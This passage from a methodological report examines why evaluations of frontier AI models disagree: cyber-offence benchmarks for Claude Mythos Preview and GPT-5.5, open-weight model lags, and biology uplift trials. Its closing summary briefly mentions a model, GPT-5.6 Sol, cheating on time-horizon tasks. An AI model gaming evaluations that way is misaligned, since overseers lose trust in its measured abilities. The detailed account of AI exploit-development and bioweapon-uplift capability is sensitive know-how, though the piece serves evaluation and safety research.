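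The simplest explanation is that V4 Pro is excellent at mathematics and science questions but noticeably weaker at hacking, long programming jobs and unfamiliar puzzles. That would explain most of the scores without anyone having cheated, and it fits DeepSeek's remark that its model only approached Opus 4.5 in agent work. Training on public tests and CAISI's settings may each have widened the gap, but there is too little evidence to say by how much.

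### A second Chinese model

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, handles some of these problems better. Z.ai, another Chinese company, had released the open-weight GLM-5.2 in June. CAISI fitted separate scales for overall capability and hacking ability, and printed the developer's claims next to its own findings.

| | Z.ai's claim | CAISI's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | None quoted | Similar to GPT-5.2, six months older |
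| Coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, for a similar number of tokens | Well below Opus 4.6 on PortBench |
| Hacking | No results | Similar to Opus 4.6, four months older |

CAISI accepted part of Z.ai's claim, agreeing that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for coding. On the public benchmark SWE-Bench Verified, CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 75% and Opus 4.8 at 87%, so the disagreement about Opus doesn't depend only on a secret test.

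For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends and found that scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. On each of those tests, GLM-5.2 and the four other models in CAISI's table scored within 4 points of one another. An evaluator who didn't use the prompt could have ranked GLM-5.2 last in mathematics instead of near the top.

The separate hacking estimate matters for safety. Someone who used the overall lag would have thought defenders had six months before a freely available model caught up with the best closed ones at hacking, when CAISI's hacking tests implied four. AISI also matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6 on its short hacking tasks, but to Opus 4.5 on its simulated networks, a lag of nearly seven months. (Epoch AI's combined hacking index put the next version, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.)

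Later in July the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a few tests, and they estimated its overall hacking ability from a single benchmark of 41 software flaws. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives that estimate a wider margin of error than those for other models. The margin allows for the small number of tasks, but not for the possibility that a model is better at exploiting browser flaws than at other kinds of hacking. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on the same benchmark in the joint assessment, compared with 21.4% ± 0.9 in CAISI's own report two weeks earlier.

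## Conflicting verdicts on Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. By mid-May, press reports had described it as level with GPT-5.5 at hacking, which OpenAI had released, and the lead developer of a widely used program had dismissed the excitement as mainly marketing. Some of the disagreement arose because people were judging two different versions of the model.

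### Anthropic's claim

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, describes "a leap" in the ability to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic gave access to the model to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to over 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million in usage credits so they could repair their software before attackers had an equally strong model.

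Anthropic's clearest evidence was about exploits, which are working attacks that use a flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the Firefox browser but turned them into exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which produced 181 exploits.

They also reported thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws. They had turned to real software partly because the model scored near the maximum on most of their existing tests. But outsiders could check few of the flaws, because over 99% were still unpatched and Anthropic withheld the details.

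### A near-tie at AISI

AISI tested both models on puzzles that it rates as expert-level and on its simulated attack on a corporate network. The results changed from one report to the next. The first row below combines AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* with the figures AISI supplied for OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The second row includes the comparison that Digital Watch reported, and the third comes from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

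| | Mythos, expert tasks | GPT-5.5, expert tasks | Mythos, network | GPT-5.5, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each model's first results | 73% | 66.7% | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| After GPT-5.5's release | 68.6% | 71.4% | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| With a newer version of Mythos | – | – | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Mythos Preview led on the expert tasks in the first row and GPT-5.5 led in the second, but neither lead means much. The margin of error on GPT-5.5's first score was 15.9 points. AISI gave each model five attempts per task, and all the percentages are consistent with 21 tasks, or 105 attempts, so 71.4% would be 75 successes and 68.6% would be 72.

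The press read the second row as a tie, as in The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. But with margins of error that wide, a near-tie is weak evidence that the models are equal.

Whether the two models were equally good at hacking mattered because OpenAI and Anthropic had released them differently. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as High capability in hacking but below Critical, and released it with safeguards. Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview, which would look like excessive caution or a publicity stunt if the models were equal.

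### Small models and a well-tested program

Other sceptics argued that much weaker models could do what Anthropic had advertised. AISLE, a company with its own system for finding software flaws, tested eight models on a flaw that Mythos Preview had found in the operating system FreeBSD. AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reports that all eight detected it, including a small model that cost $0.11 per million tokens.

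Bruce Schneier and other security experts quoted the result. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, AISLE had told the models which code to read and what kind of flaw to look for, which is much easier than searching a whole operating system. In a follow-up, *System Over Model*, AISLE scanned entire codebases with cheap models and reported new flaws that FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed.

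The FreeBSD flaw was also an easy example. David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, gave three models the files containing six flaws linked to Mythos, without saying what was wrong with them. Each model had three attempts per flaw. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 5 of 18 attempts, a Claude model in 1, and the Chinese model Kimi K2 in none. Four of the six successes were on the FreeBSD flaw. (David and Gervais call the Claude model Opus 4.7, but the identifier they list belongs to Opus 4, from May 2025.)

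No model found the 27-year-old flaw that Anthropic had publicised in another operating system, OpenBSD. But Anthropic's search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000, while David and Gervais allowed at most 15 minutes for each stage of an attempt. Their results show that these flaws are hard to find quickly, even in the right file. They don't show how much better Mythos is at finding them, because David and Gervais did not test it.

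The best-known sceptic was the lead developer of curl, a data-transfer program with over twenty billion installations. He never got direct access to Mythos Preview, but someone else used it to scan curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent him a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. He writes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that his team accepted one, of low severity, and judged three to be false positives and one to be an ordinary bug with no security implications. He saw no evidence that Mythos was much better than earlier tools.

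His team had already used several AI tools on curl, which had led to 200 to 300 fixes in under a year, so the result is hard to interpret. If a program has 20 flaws and its developers repair the 18 that earlier tools find, a new model that could have found all 20 will find only two and look much worse than those tools. The developer made a similar point, noting that the first tools had easier bugs to find. A fair comparison would run the old tools and Mythos on the same unrepaired copy of curl.

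### Two versions and two skills

In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found three sources of confusion. The first was the model version. Some evaluators tested an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, while Project Glasswing partners received a stronger one in April. AISI's near-tie came from the early checkpoint, which Epoch AI also rates as very close to GPT-5.5, so people who called the two models equal were roughly right about the version they had data on.

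AISI's later tests support this, though less strongly than may appear from the table. If the April version and GPT-5.5 were equally good, a gap as large as 6 of 10 against 3 of 10 would occur by chance more than a third of the time. The April version was also the first model to complete a second simulated attack, on an industrial control system, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

Some puzzles were also too easy to show differences in ability. Even with AISI's usual cap on tokens, the newer Mythos solved the six longest puzzles in AISI's main hacking suite on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them.

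Finally, the curl scan tested only whether Mythos could find unknown flaws, while the Firefox experiment mostly tested whether it could exploit known ones. Many people had treated these as the same ability, but they are different, so both results could be right.

Two harder tests of exploitation came out in May. One of them, *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), used 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs a web page's code. Each model was given the patch that had fixed the flaw and scored on 16 steps, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. When both models used the same simple software, with up to 300 turns per attempt, Mythos Preview reached the last step on 18 flaws and GPT-5.5 on none. GPT-5.5 reached it on one flaw when it used OpenAI's own coding software.

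Mythos's attempts cost $204 on average and GPT-5.5's cost $51, so part of the gap could reflect how much work each model did per turn. But the weaker models often stopped with plenty of turns left, which suggests that the turn limit did not hold them back. OpenAI had found a similar pattern in its own long searches for flaws in widely used software. GPT-5.5 found promising flaws but never built a complete attack, and OpenAI named exploit development as the main bottleneck.

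The other test made the gap look smaller. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) used 898 flaws in many kinds of software, with standard defences switched off and two hours allowed for each flaw.

| ExploitGym result | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Broke in through the intended flaw | 157 | 120 |
| Broke in through any flaw | 226 | 210 |
| Linux kernel, through the intended flaw | 12 | 22 |

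Mythos Preview's lead was 31% counting only the intended flaw and 8% counting any flaw. Wang and colleagues preferred the first measure because it compares models on the same problem, but an attacker would care more about the second. GPT-5.5 was well ahead on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system and the hardest category in the test.

Anthropic ran the Mythos trials and gave Mythos instructions that the other models did not get. Only a Claude model judged whether Mythos had used the intended flaw, whereas both a Claude judge and an OpenAI judge reviewed most other models' successes. In a check against human experts, the Claude judge wrongly approved 2 of 28 attacks that had used a different flaw. At that rate, about 5 of Mythos's 157 successes would be mistakes, too few to remove its lead. The effect of the extra instructions is harder to estimate.

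### How Epoch AI built its index

Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests into one index, using a version of the method behind its general capability index, and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. The April version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of that trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The models came out 16 days apart, so Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 was equal to about three and a half months of progress at the trend's rate.

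The two intervals overlap. If their errors were independent, Mythos would have roughly a 93% chance of being further ahead, but they are not really independent, because both estimates use the same trend line and many of the same tests. The figures support "probably better than GPT-5.5" more firmly than Epoch AI's wording, "much better".

The tests allowed different numbers of attempts. Most scores are pass@1, but a test of attacks on smart contracts uses pass@8, OpenAI's capture-the-flag puzzles use pass@12, and its simulated networks count as solved after one success in 16 attempts. Repeated attempts widen the gap between models when it is measured in log-odds. If one model solves every task 20% of the time and another 40%, their log-odds differ by 0.98. At pass@8 their scores become 83% and 98%, and the difference grows to 2.47. Epoch AI's general index gives each test its own slope and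 difficulty, which can account for much of this effect, so mixing the scores probably doesn't change the conclusion.

Epoch AI read several scores off published charts. A misreading of a point or two matters little for AISI's expert tasks, where the margin of error is many times larger. It matters more near 0% or 100%, where a small change in the score means a large change in log-odds.

Some tests contain impossible tasks, so Epoch AI lowered their maximum scores. For ExploitGym, it assumed that 65% of the flaws were exploitable, based on a private estimate from the benchmark's creators. The adjustment hardly affects the comparison, because both models scored far below the maximum. Their log-odds differ by 0.35 with the adjustment and 0.32 without it.

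For CyberGym, where models have to trigger 1,507 known flaws, Epoch AI set the maximum score at 95%. This adjustment turns a score of 90% into 94.7% and doubles the odds of success from 9:1 to 18:1. Epoch AI suspects the real maximum is even lower. If so, the index makes the strongest models look more alike on this test than they are.

Developers supplied many of the results, and one of these, Mythos Preview's score on Anthropic's smart-contract test, SCONE-bench, is the weakest point in the index. Epoch AI describes the test as a set of 405 contracts, and took most models' scores from a chart of success on all exploits. For Mythos Preview it entered 100%, citing a remark in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) that the model had exploited every vulnerability tested. That remark refers to an updated test with only 12 contracts, so Epoch AI seems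 to have compared scores from two different sets of tasks. A perfect score on 12 contracts is also compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%.

This could change the size of Mythos's lead, because Epoch AI names SCONE-bench as one of four tests behind much of the jump. Removing it would probably reduce the 7-month figure. It would be less likely to eliminate the lead, because Mythos beat GPT-5.5 overall on each of the other three tests (ExploitBench, ExploitGym and AISI's simulated networks). The index also leaves out Mythos's success on the industrial control system, because AISI did not publish the average number of steps completed.

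One test in the index suggests that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are nearly tied. On Irregular's CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack scenarios, Mythos Preview succeeded in 29% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 26%.

### Why a count of flaws can't settle the matter

Epoch AI found no test of spotting flaws in source code that was still hard enough to separate the best models, so it instead counted the flaws that 21 large organisations disclosed. The number of serious flaws was 2.4 times its 2025 average in April and 3.6 times in May. The increase coincided with the release of Mythos Preview, but also with a surge in spending, including Anthropic's $100 million in credits.

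These invented numbers show why the total is ambiguous:

| Flaws found | Earlier model | Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| With $10,000 | 20 | 30 |
| With $40,000 | 50 | 75 |

An organisation that switches from the earlier model with the small budget to Mythos with the large one finds 75 flaws instead of 20. The better model accounts for a factor of 1.5 and the extra money for a factor of 2.5. But the organisation sees only the two totals, so it can't tell whether the model accounted for all of the increase, some of it or none.

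Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos's main advantages in finding them were fewer false positives and better judgement of which flaws were serious. Those advantages still save a lot of work, because people have to check every report. Epoch AI based its conclusion partly on the scan of curl, from which it inferred that earlier tools had already found the flaws Mythos would have found. The scan can't establish that, because nobody ran the earlier tools again on the repaired code.

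Ford (2026) claims in *GPT-5.5 and XBOW* that GPT-5.5 "rivals Mythos" at finding flaws and does so more efficiently than any other model XBOW tested. XBOW was launching a product that used GPT-5.5, and Ford gives figures for GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 but none for Mythos.

The most direct evidence in Mythos's favour comes from Anthropic. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview and two older Claude models once on each of about 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. Mythos caused 595 crashes at the two lowest levels of severity, while the older models caused roughly 250 to 275 each. A crash usually reveals a flaw, so this suggests that Mythos finds more than twice as many flaws per run. But a Mythos run may cost much more, and GPT-5.5 was not in the comparison.

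A proper experiment would fill in all four cells of the table. Evaluators would give Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and an older model the same unpatched programs and the same set of dollar budgets, and run each model in a scaffold that suits it. Experts who didn't know which model had written each report would check which reported flaws were real and remove duplicates. The evaluators could then compare confirmed flaws per dollar at every budget, along with the hours people spent on false positives.

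Evaluators wouldn't need a separate run for every budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) recommends taking a completed run and checking what the agent had achieved by the time it reached a smaller budget. This keeps the model, the task and the random variation in the run the same, so only the budget changes.

### Evidence since June

The claim that the two models were equal at exploiting known flaws has become harder to defend. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) cites CAISI's ExploitBench scores, which give the share of attack goals each model achieved. Mythos Preview scored 57.2, compared with 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Anthropic's later Claude Opus 4.8.

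The size of the gap remains unclear. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), a November study that also uses ExploitBench, compares the models only on the 21 of 41 flaws where Mythos had already reached the top step at least once. It puts Mythos at 91.1% and GPT-5.5 at 58.6%, but this selection favours Mythos, so the figures overstate its lead. ExploitGym's results for the Linux kernel still favour GPT-5.5.

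The dispute over discovery has lasted longer. Mosk compared large US firms that had early access to Mythos Preview with technology firms in China and Russia, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The estimate is a difference between two changes:

effect = (change at firms with access) − (change at firms without access)

Disclosures at the firms with access more than doubled relative to firms without it, and the firms with access fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. This comparison is better evidence than Epoch AI's count because it removes the effect of anything that raised disclosures everywhere, such as general growth in AI security tools. But the firms with access received the model and the credits together, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

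## Biology tests that point in different directions

Evaluators can let a model attack a simulated network and see whether it gets in, but nobody can safely run the biological equivalent, so evaluators use substitutes. They give models exam questions written by experts, measure whether people do better at a related task with a model's help, or weigh all the evidence and judge whether the model has crossed a threshold. These substitutes gave very different impressions of models from mid-2025. OpenAI's o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. But when novices used o3 and similar models in a real laboratory, they completed a core set of tasks no more often than novices who had only the internet.

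### An exam for virologists

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, has questions about solving problems that come up in laboratory work with viruses. Experts wrote and reviewed the questions and left out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the full test has 279 questions, 172 of which need images, and that it measures knowledge relevant to risk rather than the ability to carry out an attack.

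In the recommended format, each question comes with 4 to 10 statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out every true statement and no false ones. This makes guessing nearly useless and magnifies small differences in knowledge. If a model judges each statement correctly with probability q, independently of the others, it gets a question with n statements right with probability

qⁿ

When each question has six statements, a model that judges 85% of statements correctly answers 38% of questions correctly, and one that judges 90% correctly answers 53%.

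Experts averaged 22% in this format, and o3 scored 44%. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model did better than 94% of virologists, even on questions from their own specialities. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. They would probably have scored higher with more time and colleagues to consult.

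If a model scores badly on the VCT after evaluators have tried hard to elicit its best performance, it probably can't give much expert help with this kind of work. A high score shows that the model has the knowledge, but not that a person who needs it could get it out, recognise it as correct and act on it.

### The same test in three safety reports

Developers don't all report the VCT in the same way. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three safety reports from spring 2025 using STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests that McCaslin and colleagues drew up after consulting 23 experts. Under STREAM, developers should report what threat a test is relevant to, how they built and graded it, which version of the model they tested and how they elicited its abilities, how uncertain the scores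 are, how people do on the same test, and what result would have changed their conclusion. If some details are too dangerous to publish, a developer can show them to an independent party who vouches for them.

All three reports included some version of the VCT:

| Model | Answer format | Gives experts' scores | Gives confidence intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | One correct option | Yes | No |
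| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | One correct option | No | Yes |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | All correct statements | Yes | No |

The test's format affected whether o3 appeared to improve on its predecessor, o1. OpenAI reported that both models scored 59% in the easier format, which suggested no progress in virology. SecureBio later tested them in the harder format and got 44% for o3 and 35% for o1. Reed and colleagues think the easier format may have been saturated. OpenAI had also used an early version of the test with slightly different questions. SecureBio published its recommended format only after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI was not ignoring established practice.

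Google DeepMind compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. They point out that the experts took the VCT in a harder format than Gemini did, which makes Gemini look better against them than it should.

Sixteen of the 23 STREAM criteria were satisfied, fully or in part, by at least one of the three reports. No report satisfied any of the other seven. No developer gave an example question, a full account of its elicitation or the results that would have led it to a different conclusion. The last omission matters most for safety, because a reader can't tell whether any score on the VCT would have changed the developer's decision. Reed and colleagues picked reports among the most detailed available, so other developers' reports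 were probably worse. All three reports came out before STREAM.

STREAM grades only the reporting. A developer could describe a poor test perfectly and get full marks. Version 1 also leaves out uplift studies.

Reporting still varies. *Beam Model Technical Report*, from November 2026, gives VCT results only for questions without images and warns readers not to treat them as results for the whole test.

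### Novices with a model to help them

Zhang and colleagues, who include SecureBio staff, gave the VCT and seven other sets of biology tasks to novices. Ten people without a science background answered the written questions over two months, alternating between using language models and using only the internet. Another 47 people, who had science backgrounds and could program, did the longer computing tasks, each either with or without models. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

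| Share of questions answered correctly | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts, internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5% | 28% | 22% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10% | 41% | 31% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | not stated | 25% | 33% |

Zhang and colleagues report that novices were 4.16 times more accurate overall with models (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. Adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is closer to three and a half times. The effect is still large, though the written results come from only ten people. The comparison with experts is also uneven, because the experts had at most half an hour per question and the novices had ample time.

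Models made no difference on a long virology task, where novices scored 58% without them and 53% with them. Zhang and colleagues had accidentally left out part of the instructions, which makes this result less reliable. They had also given everyone the published paper on which the task was based, so the people without models already had the most useful source. Uplift studies measure a model's help relative to whatever the comparison group has, so a better-equipped comparison group makes the same model look less useful.

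The novices also didn't get the full benefit of the models' abilities, even on tests that involved no laboratory work. On the VCT, o3 scored 44% by itself, while novices who could consult o3 and several other models scored 28%. On the molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49%, nearly twice the score of novices with models.

Anthropic has run uplift trials that are closer to the actual threat. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one from 2025, in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, listed no such trial for six other developers, including OpenAI and Google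 DeepMind. In 2024, OpenAI had published a study of people doing written biology tasks, but it tested an older model.

According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials showed notable uplift, but each group had only nine people. With groups that small, the 95% interval for the difference between their average scores extends about one standard deviation either way (2.12 × √(2/9) = 1.0), so the trials could distinguish only a large effect from chance.

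The trial was one of about ten kinds of evidence that Anthropic considered for Claude Opus 4, along with tests by experts, written virology tasks and a version of the VCT. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) concludes that the company could not rule out the level of uplift that required its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, so Anthropic applied them. A trial of this kind can show that a model helps people write plans that graders rate more highly, but not that the plans would work or that their writers could carry them out.

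### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested hands-on work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the largest trial of its kind. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 used the internet with AI tools blocked.

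From June to August 2025, the participants spent up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions on five tasks. Together, the tasks resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody could combine the results into anything dangerous. Participants received a goal and a list of supplies but no instructions, and they could try as often as they liked.

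Hong and colleagues preregistered their main measure, which was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from. These precautions were especially valuable because one of the funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes the developers of the models.

Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is

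(4/77) / (5/76) = 0.79

with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62 and a p-value of 0.76. None of the individual tasks showed a significant difference either, although people with models did better on four of the five.

The secondary results were more favourable to the models. Models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 69% of people succeeded with models and 55% without (p = 0.059). People with models also finished that task about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the success rates were 80% and 63%, a statistically significant difference. But that comparison is less trustworthy than the full one, because people who drop out of one group may differ from those who drop out of the other. Hong and colleagues also did not adjust for testing several tasks, which makes it more likely that one of them would look significant by chance.

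Hong and colleagues then split four of the tasks into 22 steps and found that more people with AI models than without had completed 21 of them. These 21 results are not separate pieces of evidence. Someone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so a group that starts well will lead at many later steps too. A statistical model that accounted for the order of the steps estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that access to AI models helped people get further.

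### What the trial could not exclude

So few people finished the core tasks that two more successes in the group with models would have put it ahead of the group without them. The upper end of the interval, 2.62, would correspond to models raising the completion rate from 6.6% to about 17%.

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher completion rates, of 19% without models and 40% with them. The biologists and experienced forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% and 27%. These figures imply that models would multiply the completion rate by 2.1 and 2.3 respectively, and both factors lie inside the trial's interval. The forecasters were wrong about how many people would finish, but the trial doesn't rule out their estimate of how much models would multiply that number.

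The trial's statistical power supports the same conclusion. If models had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If they had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%.

Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a hierarchical model, the approach that government institutes used in their joint hacking tests. They estimated that AI models make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the true effect is positive. (The upper end matches that of the main result by coincidence.) They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered. It is still the best single estimate from the trial. It makes a tenfold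 effect on novices very unlikely for those models, but leaves both a doubling and no effect quite possible.

One task, growing cells, also left little room for improvement. 55% of people succeeded without a model, so even a perfect assistant could have raised the success rate by a factor of 1.8 at most.

Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials for the trial and simplified some of the tasks. Making a virus from scratch would be much harder, so the 5% completion rate does not estimate how often a novice could do it.

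### Why both results can be right

The VCT tests whether a model knows the answer, while the laboratory trial, which involved the same generation of models, also depended on whether people could do the work with their hands. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model or other resource, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. Unlimited attempts over eight weeks probably also narrowed the gap between the groups, because people without a model could learn from their own failures, which an exam doesn't allow.

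Experts also wrote the VCT's questions, and they know the right terms and include the details that matter. Novices have to work out what to ask and whether to believe the answer. In a DNA assembly task, the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials, mistakes that an experienced biologist might have spotted. Participants with models submitted their first requests for supplies sooner than those without, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Of the participants with models, 40% never gave them an image, although most VCT questions depend on one.

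Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that using the models more would have helped the novices, since heavier users were not significantly more successful at growing cells. The estimate is very imprecise, though, and how much someone used a model doesn't show how skillfully they used it. By the end of the trial, participants with models had become less convinced that the models were helping, while those without had become more convinced that they were missing out.

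The trial's results also lagged behind the newest models. Participants got access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended and to Claude Opus 4.1 only in its final week, so most of the work relied on older models. The results appeared in February 2026, the same month as Claude Opus 4.6. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate. Question sets can produce a score for a new model within days, which is a major reason developers keep using them despite their weaknesses.

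The trial therefore doesn't refute Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4, one of the models the participants used. Anthropic had said only that it couldn't rule out dangerous uplift, and the trial can't rule it out either, because its results are compatible with a doubling. But the trial counts against reading "better than 94% of virologists" to mean that the model gives a beginner a virologist's abilities.

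### Anthropic's two thresholds

By 2026 Anthropic was using two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain known weapons and use them. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the rare expertise that a well-funded team would need to develop a novel weapon.

Anthropic found it increasingly hard to judge whether its models had reached the higher threshold, CB-2. In June it treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's safety report covering Mythos 5, calls the CB-2 judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models. (Fable is the same model with extra safeguards for general release.) Anthropic also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which seems close to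 CB-2 but evidently fell short of it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists an update to the threshold for novel weapons, so judgements made before and after the update may apply slightly different standards.

On 1 September, Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 to be below CB-2, with some uncertainty. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the published evidence, agrees with the verdict but finds the evidence thin. Anthropic relied mostly on experts who worked with the model and found that it lacked strategic judgement, expert-level original ideas and a reliable sense of its own accuracy. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three assessed chemical weapons.

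The reviewers also suspected that Anthropic had underestimated the model on one automated design task. Anthropic allowed the model a million tokens, worth about $50, and compared it with people who had two to three hours. The reviewers estimate that the people had 2 to 10 times the resources. Based on the reviewers' own figures for researchers' pay, the people's time alone would be worth $300 to $750, or 6 to 15 times as much as the tokens. A larger token budget might have raised the model's score, as it has in many hacking tests.

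Their most serious criticism was that Anthropic reported no independent testing for chemical and biological risks, although it had given other organisations a version of Mythos 5.1 to test for other risks, such as the model acting autonomously. Judgements that rest on a few experts' impressions most need checking by a second group of experts, because nobody can recalculate them from published data.

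Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) also places that model at CB-1 but below CB-2. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across Anthropic's tests and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. Anthropic released it with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5.1. Comparing a new model with a similar one is a sensible way to judge it quickly, but the second verdict then depends on the first. If the experts had underestimated Mythos 5.1, the same error would probably carry over to Opus 5.5.

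In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either, the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. He agreed, but doubted that tests like these would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

Neither the VCT nor the laboratory trial could settle a question about CB-2. The VCT covers problems that experts already know how to solve, and results from novices who struggle with standard techniques reveal little about what a model could do for a professional team. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three exploratory tests from OpenAI's November safety report that come closer to settling such a question. In one, a model predicts whether unpublished experiments will support a hypothesis. In another, it tries to invent new computational methods, and in the third, it runs a simulated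 laboratory with harmless organisms.

A model that failed all three tests would be unlikely to replace a scarce expert. Success would be harder to interpret, as it is with the VCT. The prediction test uses only 21 experimental results from seven academics, so a few lucky or unlucky predictions could change the score a lot. A simulated laboratory leaves out the physical work that most of the novices in Boston failed at.

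## What the cases share and how to measure disagreement

In all six AI cases, competent evaluators published results that seemed to contradict one another. Some gaps came from errors, some from choices that a careful team could defend, and some from measuring different quantities. (The joint tests have two rows below because the gaps in mathematics and reading had different causes.)

| Case | Size of the gap | Main cause | Kind |
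|---|---|---|---|
| Joint tests of Llama 3.1: mathematics | 90% and 96% | Answer parsing and token limits | Error |
| Joint tests of Llama 3.1: reading | 73 and 83 points | Prompts | Defensible choice |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | 11 and over 270 hours | How to count cheating | Different quantities |
| GPT-5's hacking ability | No simulated networks broken into; 79% on XBOW's benchmark | Tasks and agent software | Different quantities, plus a defensible choice of software |
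| DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag | 2 and 8 months | Choice of tests | Defensible choice |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Level with GPT-5.5; well ahead of it | Model versions and skills tested | Different quantities |
| Biology, models from mid-2025 | Twice the experts' score; no clear help to novices | Written exam or laboratory work | Different quantities |

Only the defensible choices produce structural uncertainty. An error goes away once someone fixes it, as the Singaporean team did with its parser. The virology exam and the laboratory trial measure different quantities, so their results don't conflict, and more testing should not make them converge.

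The classification depends on what the evaluators want to know. METR's three scoring rules for GPT-5.6 Sol suit different questions. But if evaluators want to know how the model would have done without being able to cheat, the three figures are competing estimates of one quantity, and the gap between them is structural.

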